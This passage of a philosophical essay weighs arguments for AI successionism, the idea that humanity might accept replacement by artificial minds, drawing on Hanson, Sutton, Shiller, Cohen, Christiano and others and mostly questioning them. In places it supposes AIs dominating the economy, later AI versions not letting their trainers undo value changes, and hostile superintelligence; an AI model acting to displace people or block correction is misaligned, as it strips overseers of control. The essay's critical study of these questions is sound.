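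The human generation is also an imperfect unit for measuring changes in values. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, according to Gallup, which is too fast to be explained only by the young replacing the old. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise from 1988 to 2010 came from people changing their minds. Hanson often counts doublings of the economy instead of generations. By his figures, as Lantz reports them, the economy now doubles about every 15 years, but doubling took around 1,000 years a few centuries ago and 250,000 years in the time of hunter-gatherers. This speedup might explain why values changed slowly for so long and quickly in recent centuries. If each doubling replaced 2% of values, half would be gone in about 500 years at today's pace, and in about 35 years if the economy doubled every year.

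But people now alive have good reason to care about calendar time. They have one lifetime in which to learn new skills, vote out a bad government or move their savings. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson said that we could adapt fast enough even if the economy doubled every year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked who "we" were, and Hanson replied that he meant whoever dominated the economy. If AIs dominated it, they might adapt to a pace that was too fast for any human.

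One advantage of fast change is that the people who trained the first AI could still be at work when the thirty-fifth version appeared, whereas nobody lives through the thousand years that 35 human generations take. The trainers could compare the two versions' values and perhaps return to the earlier one. This would help only if they noticed the change in time and the newer versions let them undo it.

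### Change that people would endorse

Some of the values that disappear are no loss. *A model of value drift* distinguishes growth in wisdom from the erosion of values that people hold dear. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one: Values are malleable* that values can change, and the next post in the series separates legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing them. The model counts both kinds of change as loss. If half the 2% that changed each generation came from reflection that people would endorse, only 1% would be value drift in the strict sense. After 35 generations, 70% of the original values would have survived or changed for reasons the first generation could accept.

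Hanson often reminds people that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. But almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. As Carlsmith points out, beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that we hadn't forced our values on them. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the Greeks would have been glad. Aristotle defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it was wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

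Mowshowitz thinks most ancient people would, after reflection, accept most of our values. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits, for example, might stop when he learned that there weren't any. Hanson answered with a list of things ancient people would hate, including our neglect of family lineages and our disrespect for elders, and added that arguments rarely change people's values. This is awkward for Hanson, because if the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after careful reflection, and we should leave the future alone as they did, we can expect a future that would horrify us in the same way. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be.

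People who reflect on their values may not all reach the same conclusions. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. Carlsmith replies that this could be just as true of people. Someone whose opinion of press freedom depends on which question they are asked first might also reach a different conclusion depending on which argument they hear first. Humans start out more similar to each other than to an AI, which is a reason to expect more agreement among them, but nobody has measured how much more.

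Developers can ask living people whether they approve of a new AI's values, and can explain the reasons for any change, whereas we can't ask Aristotle what he thinks of us. But people's answers will only make a difference while they can still refuse.

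## Whether expected change is a reason to accept replacement

People may still be able to refuse replacement by machines. Step 4 claims that they would lose nothing special by accepting it because humanity was going to change anyway, but that doesn't follow. Latin turned into French and Italian while each generation kept speaking, whereas the native languages of Tasmania disappeared because violence and disease killed most of their speakers. It is true that languages always change, but saying so about both cases misses this difference.

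Step 4 therefore needs further support. Robin Hanson appeals to evolution and Richard Sutton to inevitability, while others argue that nothing is lost if whatever replaces us is at least as good.

### What evolution favours

Hanson thinks recent progress in AI has set off an instinctive fear of strange and powerful rivals. In his Quillette article, he calls directing this fear at AIs "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection generally favours instincts to help one's descendants, even those very different from oneself.

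To show that AIs are descendants, he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks most human "genes" have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. When those AIs help build better ones, they will usually pass on the same tendencies.

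Hanson compares AI to settling space. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone on Earth for fear that the inhabitants of space, which is so big, would eventually dominate and might kill those who stayed behind. He reasons that nobody lives in space yet, and that evolution gives people no general reason to oppose one kind of descendant for the sake of another. He makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space.

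In the case of AI, the exception covers nearly everyone. If machines come to run the world, hardly any parent's children will be well suited to it. Hanson could answer that the parents' cultural heirs will thrive, but this treats DNA and culture as a single inheritance when they are passed on differently. Children get their DNA from two parents, but they get their words, songs and opinions from teachers, friends and strangers as well, some of whom died centuries ago. A person's cultural line can therefore succeed while their genetic line ends, as when a Catholic priest has thousands of cultural heirs and no children.

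In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the standard rule for when selection favours helping a relative. A gene for helping spreads if rB > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up and B is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the relative is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for a child and 1/8 for a great-grandchild, so selection favours giving up one child to help a great-grandchild only if the great-grandchild gains more than eight. An AI has no DNA, so r is zero and no benefit to the AI is large enough. Hanson would need a cultural version of r, and it isn't obvious that this would help him, because an AI trained on the writing of millions of people is no closer to you than to your neighbour.

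Even if the biology supported Hanson, it wouldn't show what anyone should do. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Selection favours this behaviour, but nobody thinks that justifies a stepfather killing his stepchildren. Couples who use contraception reduce their number of descendants and do nothing wrong.

Hanson may only mean that the fear of AI is a misfiring instinct that we should trust less. That is reasonable advice for someone who fears AIs just because they are strange, but not for someone who thinks an AI might kill them.

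### Sutton's case for inevitability

Sutton gave Patel four reasons to expect succession:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

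Patel accepted these reasons and the conclusion that AIs or augmented humans are bound to succeed us, but each reason is open to some doubt.

A technology is hard to stop without agreement, but rivals have managed to limit some. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China kept testing there for years, so the treaty reduced such tests without ending them. A similar agreement on AI might delay succession, even if it couldn't rule it out.

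Given enough time, researchers will probably come to understand intelligence. But machines may take over before then, because developers can already build language models without understanding in any detail how they work. Sutton says that people have always made new intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding what they made. He welcomes AI as the start of an age of design, in which we do understand what we make. He ranks this age with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the four great stages of the universe. If we lost control to systems that nobody understood, it would happen without the understanding he celebrates.

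People can also know how to make something and not make it. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Cloning people offers little profit or military advantage, though, while superintelligence seems to offer plenty of both. Sutton is probably right that researchers will keep working toward it unless governments prevent them.

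His claim about power describes relations between humans and chimpanzees better than relations among humans. The cleverest people seldom rule, because power also depends on property, law, allies and numbers. If AIs become only somewhat cleverer than us, institutions might restrain them. If the gap is as wide as the one between us and chimpanzees, it would be rash to count on institutions to do so.

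Someone who thinks each of the four claims is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should think all four together are about 66% likely, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Sutton could answer that each claim becomes more certain the longer we wait. But his conclusion is broad enough to cover both a world run by people with improved memories and a world in which machines have killed everyone. Sutton told Patel that there could be good and bad outcomes, so even if succession were certain, that wouldn't be a reason to accept whichever kind arrives first.

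Even if succession is certain to happen eventually, its date is still open. Suppose the chance of succession is 2% each year. It will almost surely happen, after an average wait of 50 years. If people reduced the chance to 1% a year, it would still almost surely happen, but the average wait would be 100 years. Someone with 50 years left to live would then have a 61% chance of not seeing it, up from 36%.

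The fact that everyone will die has never been a defence to a charge of murder. A killer takes away the years the victim would otherwise have had, and a violent death differs from a peaceful one at ninety. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers a similar argument about extinction. If we had escaped extinction on one date, the same cause might have killed us slightly later, so extinction on any particular date might seem only a small loss.

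He compares this to a puzzle about a young person who steps in front of a bus and is killed. Most of us would think of the decades she would have had if the bus had missed her. But if we imagine that she would otherwise have survived the crash with terrible injuries and died a few weeks later, her death deprived her of very little. In the same way, the loss from an early replacement depends on how long humans would otherwise have continued and how well they would have lived.

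Sutton also told Patel that people should recognise how little control they have over the long-term future. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and would rather people work on local goals, such as their families' goals. He pointed out that most people have no say in who controls the atom bombs. But a few do, and leading AI researchers have more influence over AI than almost anyone else.

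He is open to change partly because he thinks the world is now "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

### Keeping what already exists

Even if our successors would be better than us, there might be a reason to object to being replaced, beyond the deaths of the people who would die in the process. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. This conservatism about value has little to do with conservative politics, and Cohen himself was a lifelong socialist.

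In one of his examples, somebody destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thought anyone who did this cheerfully would be treating the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserved to be valued. He also thought that people can value things for a personal connection, as someone might value their grandmother's ring, and that we should accept some things as given. A large enough improvement could outweigh the bias and justify a replacement, according to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which the essay later appeared.

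In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes Cohen's view from Samuel Scheffler's. For Cohen, anything that exists and is valuable for its own sake gives us a reason to preserve it. Scheffler thinks the reason also depends on our valuing it. Valuing involves attachment, and he argues that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and so only to things that exist. This would explain why people who love humanity don't feel the same about successors who might be better, since they can't yet be attached to such beings, even if they hope for them.

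In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) applies similar reasoning to our species. He contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he prefers, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. According to Mogensen, Frick finds this value in our unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. His view explains the common wish for humanity to continue indefinitely, but it doesn't support fitting as many people as possible onto the planet.

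If those capacities are what matter, an artificial mind that had them might carry on what made humanity valuable. Finneron-Burns observes that Frick doesn't settle what the survival of humanity means. Mogensen expects conservatives to care whether descendants resemble existing people in mind and body, and so to exclude any who become radically alien. A reasoning machine may be an acceptable replacement to someone who admires humans for their capacity to reason, but not to someone who is attached to human beings.

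A transhumanist might use the transient-pattern claim to reply to Cohen that humanity is one of the valuable things that are short-lived by nature. Cohen accepted that there are such things, including bonfires and shooting stars, and Nebel adds sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements. Nebel doesn't think we would have reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever even if we could.

This is a good reason not to insist that humanity stay exactly as it is. But letting humanity end in its own time is different from ending it early, while people still benefit from it. Judging by how long other hominin species lasted, ours could continue for hundreds of thousands of years. Nebel's own version of conservatism is also harder to answer this way. He bases our reasons to preserve things on concern for things that can fare well or badly. That clearly includes living people, though it is less clear that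 a species has a good of its own.

Another reply is that past conservatives could have blocked the improvements that produced us. Mogensen mentions that today's tropical rainforests arose from the asteroid impact behind the last mass extinction. A conservative at the time would have wanted to deflect the asteroid, and if that had happened, the rainforests that later conservatives want to save would not exist. Likewise, a conservative hunter-gatherer might have rejected farming, and with it everything farming made possible.

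Some past improvements are compatible with Cohen's view. He didn't think unjust social arrangements deserved preserving, so his view doesn't support slavery, and vaccination against smallpox destroyed nothing that anyone cherished. Farming is a harder case because it displaced ways of life that had value. A conservative can say that this was a real loss and that the gains eventually made up for it. The people who lost out may still have been right to resist, just as a dinosaur who understood the asteroid would have been right to fear it, whatever evolved afterwards.

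The strength of the bias matters a good deal. Suppose the human future is worth 100 units and conservatives require any replacement to be at least 20% better. Successors worth 110 would not be good enough, but successors worth 1,000 would. Successionists often have something like the larger number in mind. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Daniel Faggella, the organiser of the "Worthy Successor" symposium, describing a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents". A moderate conservative who believed him would have to rely on other objections, above all the objection to killing people.

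Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. They might then prefer an old cathedral to a slightly more beautiful new one. Likewise, they would favor replacing humanity only if the successors were valuable enough to make up for the loss of a species with a 300,000-year history. But Sass also thinks we may have stronger reasons to preserve historic things than the amount of their value suggests, which is closer to Cohen's own view.

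Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen adds that a conservative should deplore what humans have done to other species. Over the past 500 years, species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as species did in the great mass extinctions. These are serious charges, but they are poor grounds for replacing us with AIs, which might treat other animals worse. They also count against particular people and ways of living, and newborn children are not guilty of them.

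### Caring about strange successors

If step 5 is right that what matters is the good of those who come after us, we might put our successors' interests ahead of our own. But the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that we should generally care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today.

His reason isn't simply that they live later. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on without anyone noticing, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. Discounting by date also has absurd effects over long periods. If a benefit loses 0.01% of its importance per year of delay, our interests count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people a million years from now.

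Riedener relies instead on how different those people will be. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objectively good things, such as friendship and achievement, and that far-future lives will contain goods we can't imagine. Our descendants might sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around the audience. We could help bring this about, but we couldn't appreciate what was good about it. We would be like someone who has lost their sense of taste and compliments the chef on the soup. Riedener calls such actions inauthentic.

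He also thinks they would add little meaning to our lives. He imagines a man named Egan, who donates sperm, and a woman named Djamila, who raises the resulting daughter with great care. The daughter's very good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, even if he could have predicted it, because the daughter's virtues and friendships reflect her mother's character and effort. At best, our influence on people a million years from now would be like Egan's.

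If Riedener is right, the transient-pattern claim weakens step 5. The more humanity changes, the less we can understand or shape what makes our successors' lives good, and the less reason we have to put them ahead of people alive now. The same may be true of artificial minds that arrive within decades if they are strange enough, though our influence on them would be much more direct.

Riedener thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now, and objects only to letting it override nearly everything else. His point about authenticity depends on his theory of a good life. If pleasure were all that mattered, we could understand what is good for our successors.

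Another difficulty is that some distant descendants may turn out to be like us. In Riedener's example, even a one in ten thousand chance of this could mean that our actions affect an expected 100 billion lives like ours. He replies that the chance may be smaller still, and that our part in those lives would be almost entirely accidental. His argument is no reason to be calm about a catastrophe that would kill people now alive, since we understand their good very well.

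### Waiting to find out

People don't yet know whether artificial successors would flourish, suffer or feel nothing. When a choice is irreversible and more information may come, putting it off can be valuable because it keeps the choice open. Economists call this option value.

Suppose keeping humanity as it is has a value of 0, and replacing it now has an equal chance of being worth +10 or −10. The expected value of replacing it now is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Now suppose people could wait until they knew which it was, but waiting would reduce any gain by a tenth. If the successors turned out to be good, people would replace humanity and get 9. If not, they would keep humanity and get 0. The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5.

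In this example, replacing humanity now would lose nothing on average, much as in step 4. It would still be a mistake, because it would give up a choice worth 4.5.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as people become more confident that the successors would be good:

| Chance that successors would be good | Value of replacing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7.2 |
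| 90% | 8 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.55 |

Above about 91%, it would be better not to wait. Waiting would also be pointless if the delay used up the whole gain, or if people learned nothing from it. Another century of research might settle very little about consciousness. If the evidence at the end of the wait were right only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 9 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.6 at even odds. If it were right less than about 53% of the time, people would do better to ignore it and keep humanity as it is.

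Waiting also fails if people can't refuse at the end, for example because a reckless company has already imposed bad successors on everyone. If the chance of this were d, waiting would be worth (1 − d) × 4.5 − d × 10, which is negative if d is above about 31%. Even then, the better response might be to stop the company. Value drift could also be a problem, because those who finally choose might no longer care about what we wanted them to protect.

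Jan Kulveit, the AI safety researcher who wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, makes a similar but non-quantitative case for waiting. He accepts that some future version of humanity may want to hand over to AI. But he thinks people could first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and would then be better able to decide. We don't fully understand consciousness or value, so if we replaced humanity now, we might destroy something irreplaceable without knowing what it was.

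### From possible successors to likely ones

Most of Kulveit's October 2025 essay is about why people find successionism attractive. He describes the strain of building something that may be deadly, sadness about becoming obsolete, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and a habit of trusting progress that has served people well for centuries.

He thinks the ideas that relieve these tensions will come mostly from recombining older ones. His examples include contempt for humans as "dumb apes", campaigns against prejudice, extended to cover machines, talk of AIs as our children, and claims to know where history is heading. Hanson's argument from descent and Sutton's from inevitability both recombine older ideas in this way.

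Explaining why the two arguments spread doesn't refute either of them. Kulveit considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but he says his essay is mostly about how they spread. A similar explanation would fit some opponents of successionism, since people who warn of doom can also see themselves as heroes. At most, his account is a reason not to treat the popularity of successionism among AI developers as evidence for it.

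His criticism of how successionists argue is more damaging. He says they often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen and even be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument.

Suppose engineers could build ten kinds of successor, one worth +10 and nine worth −10 each. A good successor would be possible, but if companies chose among the ten for reasons unrelated to how good they were, the expected value of succession would be 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Someone who longed for the good kind would have more reason than most to stop companies from building the first successor that worked.

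## Whether a world of better-off successors would be better

Suppose engineers could ensure that every successor they built was the good kind. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should then let humanity die out, so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives. His paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), is the most direct academic defence of step 5, the claim that what matters is the good of those who come after.

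### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, love, creativity and whatever free will we have. He also assumes that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out our defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. As a result, we age, want things we can't have, and treat one another cruelly. Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on.

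His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that if we could make later generations much better off while giving up relatively little ourselves, we ought to do it, even if this changes who will exist. He derives it from a belief most people already hold, that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own.

Someone might accept the second principle but reject the first because they think harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction breaks down when a choice determines who will exist. No particular person becomes better or worse off, because each option leads to different people living at a different level of well-being. A rule against lowering well-being can then only forbid choosing the lower level, which amounts to requiring the higher one. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the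 distant future, so if only the harm counted, hardly any policy would be permissible.

The rest of the argument is that human lives are far from the best possible lives, and the land and energy that support them could support better ones. The conclusion is that once artificial creatures can live much better lives and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

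He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being smaller than the one before, with the last humans enjoying the company of their artificial offspring. He thinks replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but doesn't say that it is a duty or that anyone should be barred from having children. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

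Shiller answers three objections, one of which is that struggle and failure give human lives their depth. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be meaningless, but thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches their children to mismanage money so that being solvent will mean more later. If some imperfection is good for a creature, its designers can include it.

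Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that starting from scratch will be easier than repairing bodies that didn't evolve to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, that humans have destroyed much of nature's diversity, and that a few small human communities could remain.

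These replies depend heavily on the assumption that designers can choose whatever traits they like. If they can, pointing to an admirable human quality is a weak objection, because the successors could have it too. Today's developers have nothing like this control, since they train a language model and then find out what traits it has. Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests three ways to resist it: deny that we could make artificial minds or know that we had made them, find something in humans that nothing could replace, or hold that we owe future generations very little.

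### Adding up the gains

In this example, eight billion people are alive now, and ten more generations of eight billion, either humans or successors, will follow. The welfare scores below are invented, and a life that scores zero is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it.

| | Humans continue | Successors follow |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each person alive now | 60 | 50 |
| Welfare of each later individual | 60 | 90 |
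| Total welfare | 5,280 billion | 7,600 billion |

According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it. With replacement, people now alive lose 8 × 10 = 80 billion units, but the successors have 80 × 30 = 2,400 billion more than later humans would have had. The total view therefore favours replacement by a wide margin.

It would also favour replacements that Shiller rules out. With these numbers, the total would still be higher if the last humans led lives of torment, as long as their average score stayed above −240. The successors needn't be better off than humans, either. If the same resources could support twice as many of them at a score of 40, the total would be 400 + 160 × 40 = 6,800 billion, still more than humans would have. Handfield's *A good exit* discusses the extreme version of this, which philosophers call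 the repugnant conclusion. For any large population with excellent lives, some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better on the total view.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The successors in the table have good lives, but replacement doesn't make them better off, because without it they wouldn't have existed. For the same reason, the later humans who never exist lose nothing. The choice affects the welfare of only the eight billion people now alive, and each of them loses 10 units, so replacement is worse.

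This view has trouble with what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up resources to make people slightly richer today. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so almost everyone alive owes their existence to it. They may have a score of 30, when different people could have had 60. But their lives are worth living and they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy isn't worse for any of them. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the policy, though nearly everyone thinks the government did wrong.

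A common remedy is the principle that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is better if those who exist are better off. This explains why the government should have saved resources. But it also favours replacement in the table, where 80 billion individuals follow in both cases. Anyone who uses this principle to condemn ruining the climate needs a reason not to apply it to machines.

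People can also combine the two views by giving extra weight to the living. To reject the trade in this example, they would have to count each unit of welfare lost by a living person more than 30 times as much as a unit gained by replacing later humans with successors. That is a lot of extra weight for a loss of 10 units. The trade would be much easier to reject if replacement meant killing anyone.

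### Whether unlived lives are a loss

Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues that adding happy beings to the world has no value in itself. He imagines you have a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody will ever be in contact with them. He thinks you do nothing bad if you put the wand down without using it.

Bramble also imagines a far future in which people have achieved everything they could hope to in art, science and morality. They are thoroughly content and decide unanimously to have no children, so that humanity ends at its best. He sees nothing to regret in this, even though trillions of happy people will never live. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed, writing that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But Sidgwick would have had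 much less to object to if happy artificial minds replaced the missing children.

Bramble suggests that people confuse what is sad with what is bad. It is very sad when an old woman dies with no living friends or relatives and somebody throws out her treasured possessions, but he thinks throwing them out makes nothing worse. He believes a similar sadness makes the end of humanity seem bad to us beyond the harm to the last generation.

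Misery makes his conclusion about the wand harder to accept. If a second wand created trillions of beings in agony, waving it would be monstrous, even though none of them would otherwise have existed. Many people want to say that creating misery is bad but creating happiness is neutral, an asymmetry that is difficult to justify. If it is correct, however, making successors could never improve the world by adding happy lives, and could make it much worse if some of them suffered.

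Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy the whole human future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether ordinary people agree, using samples of the British and American public and British students, totalling 2,507 people.

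Their version compared no catastrophe, one that killed 80% of humanity, and one that killed everyone. Participants said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the smaller catastrophe or the one between the two catastrophes. Those who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In an experiment with members of the British public, the results depended strongly on how the researchers described the case:

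| What participants considered | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Humans dying, with no further prompt | 23% |
| Zebras dying instead of humans | 44% |
| Humans becoming infertile, with nobody killed | 47% |
| Humans dying, with a prompt to think about long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humans dying, when survivors would have gone on to a utopian future | 77% |

Most people wanted to prevent extinction. But they seem to have thought mainly about the victims, and fewer than a quarter shared Parfit's judgement until something drew their attention to the future. This partly supports Bramble, though the infertility result fits his view less well, since nobody in that case dies early. The last row suggests that people care how good the future would be as well as whether there is one. None of these cases included successors, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would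 think a machine utopia made up for the loss.

### Whether successors would experience anything

Shiller's argument depends on the successors being conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. In the earlier example, suppose their lives score 90 if they are conscious and zero if they aren't. Replacement then has an expected total of 400 billion + p × 7,200 billion, where p is the probability that they are conscious. This exceeds the 5,280 billion for humans only if p is above about 68%. Someone who accepts the total view and thinks p is 50% should therefore oppose replacement.

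Shiller briefly argues that machines could be conscious. If artificial parts can do everything neurons do, we could combine them into creatures that act just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that they felt as we do. He admits that this is open to debate and that it is very reasonable to doubt we could ever know.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, is less worried that such offspring might feel nothing. He argues that we can't observe other people's experiences either, so we infer them from behaviour or by analogy with our own. If artificial offspring behaved as though they were sentient, he thinks the possibility that they felt nothing should trouble us no more than the possibility that all future humans will feel nothing.

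This is too quick, because we have evidence about other people besides their behaviour. They have brains like ours and came about in the same way. Behaviour is also weak evidence when someone has trained a system to imitate it. A language model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain could describe pain well whether or not it felt any.

Some philosophers think unconscious successors could still be worth having. In 2024, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed that people prepare artificial successors in case a catastrophe such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic kills everyone. They seem to allow that these successors could be psychologically continuous with us without being conscious. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, Erler accepts that this is coherent. If beliefs and memories are defined by what they do, an unconscious system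 could have yours, so you might survive human extinction without ever experiencing anything again.

But Erler doubts that such survival would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years of life without any awareness, even if we became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that no conscious being would ever read. He also asks us to imagine a world full of systems like AlphaZero that keep advancing science and culture with nobody there to notice.

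Handfield's example of a meteorite that will kill everyone leads to a similar conclusion. In the example, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive the meteorite for some time if one person were first kicked hard in the shins. He finds it extremely difficult to believe that paintings nobody will see could be worth the kick.

The insurance policy has practical problems too. Critics can say that the money would do more good if spent on preventing extinction. Erler thinks it would be irresponsible not to plan for the worst case, but he points out that a hostile superintelligence could interfere with this plan. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors from it could presumably also protect humans.

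### What successors would want

Conscious successors might still have bad lives or treat one another terribly. The post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes and rejects a common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants "whatever they choose to do". He suspects that people have this intuition because they compare AIs to children, and thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. We might then picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

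Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI can suffer from whether its goals would be good to achieve. If it can suffer, we have reason to treat it well, but only good goals would be a reason to let it run the world. Many humans can suffer but lack good goals, such as a tyrant, whom we shouldn't torture but also shouldn't give an army.

He thought minds that had evolved in a simulated world, as we did in ours, would be one promising kind of successor. If those minds, in our position, would hand their world to beings like us, each side would have some reason to be generous to the other. This assumes that people could predict how the simulated minds would behave once they had real power, and AI is hard to trust because such predictions are difficult.

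*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful. It argues that people imagine AIs with random or alien goals because they have in mind the stereotype of a machine that wants only paperclips. It finds it unclear whether AIs that don't share human preferences would be less likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. It tentatively concludes that work to give AIs human preferences may be neutral for total welfare. That work looks much more valuable to anyone who cares specifically about people now alive, since AIs with human preferences would probably keep them alive and improve their lives.

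In *AI After Us*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) asked Faggella what makes a "worthy successor" and which kinds of succession to avoid. Faggella's two main criteria are consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he means that a successor should keep creating and expanding its own powers. Requiring consciousness excludes the unread novels and unwatched chess games, and requiring autopoiesis excludes a mind that sits in permanent bliss and does nothing else.

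A conscious conqueror that grew more powerful every year would meet both. Shiller also wants successors to be caring, loyal and respectful. Each extra requirement makes it less likely that an actual AI will qualify. Suppose you are 80% confident that the successors in the table would be conscious and, if they were, 80% confident that their values would give them lives worth 90. If their lives are worth nothing otherwise, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is below the 68% that replacement needs. Any chance of widespread suffering would further weaken the case for replacement.

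### What the last humans would lose

Shiller assumes that replacement would do comparatively little harm to people now alive. Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but everyone else will die thirty days after you do. He thinks you would lose interest in much of what you now care about, even though you would be no worse off yourself. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in continuing the research. He also imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no new people are born. He expects despair here too, which suggests that people rely on having successors of some kind, including ones they have no personal connection to.

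Handfield builds this into a simple model. A generation's well-being is w = p + s, where p is the private goods it produces and enjoys itself, and s is the shared goods it gets when later generations continue its projects. Suppose people now alive have 45 units of private goods and 15 of shared goods, which gives them the 60 in the table. They would have only 45 if nobody came after them, and 50 if artificial successors continued a third of what they cared about.

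The successors needn't belong to our species. According to Handfield, cultural continuity is what matters for shared goods. If aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to write the symphonies we had hoped our grandchildren would write, we would gain nothing. But artificial minds that learned music from us and developed it further could count as our cultural descendants.

Danaher thinks artificial offspring might serve us even better than biological children. His paper opens with a *Star Trek* episode in which the android Data builds himself a daughter, and he argues that we should hope to become more like Data. Artificial offspring that shared our values could work tirelessly on our scientific and moral projects. Because they wouldn't need oxygen or water and could live long enough to reach other stars, those projects might outlast the Sun. Making them would also spare women the burdens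 of pregnancy. Danaher wants people to create such offspring mainly because it would make our own lives more meaningful, whereas Shiller wants it for the sake of the offspring.

If Danaher is right, s could rise. If s were 20 instead of 15, people now alive would score 65 and replacement would be better for them too, so even a person-affecting view would favour it.

Danaher repeats Scheffler's thought experiment with a next generation made up entirely of beings like Data, to show that we could care this much about artificial beings. He expects us to feel just as much despair if a disaster were going to destroy them thirty days after we die. He may be right, but human writers invented Data and a human actor played him. Danaher also stipulates that these artificial offspring share our outlook and have abilities at most slightly beyond the human range, since drastically different minds might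 not care about our projects. The superhuman successors Faggella hopes for are therefore poor candidates for this role.

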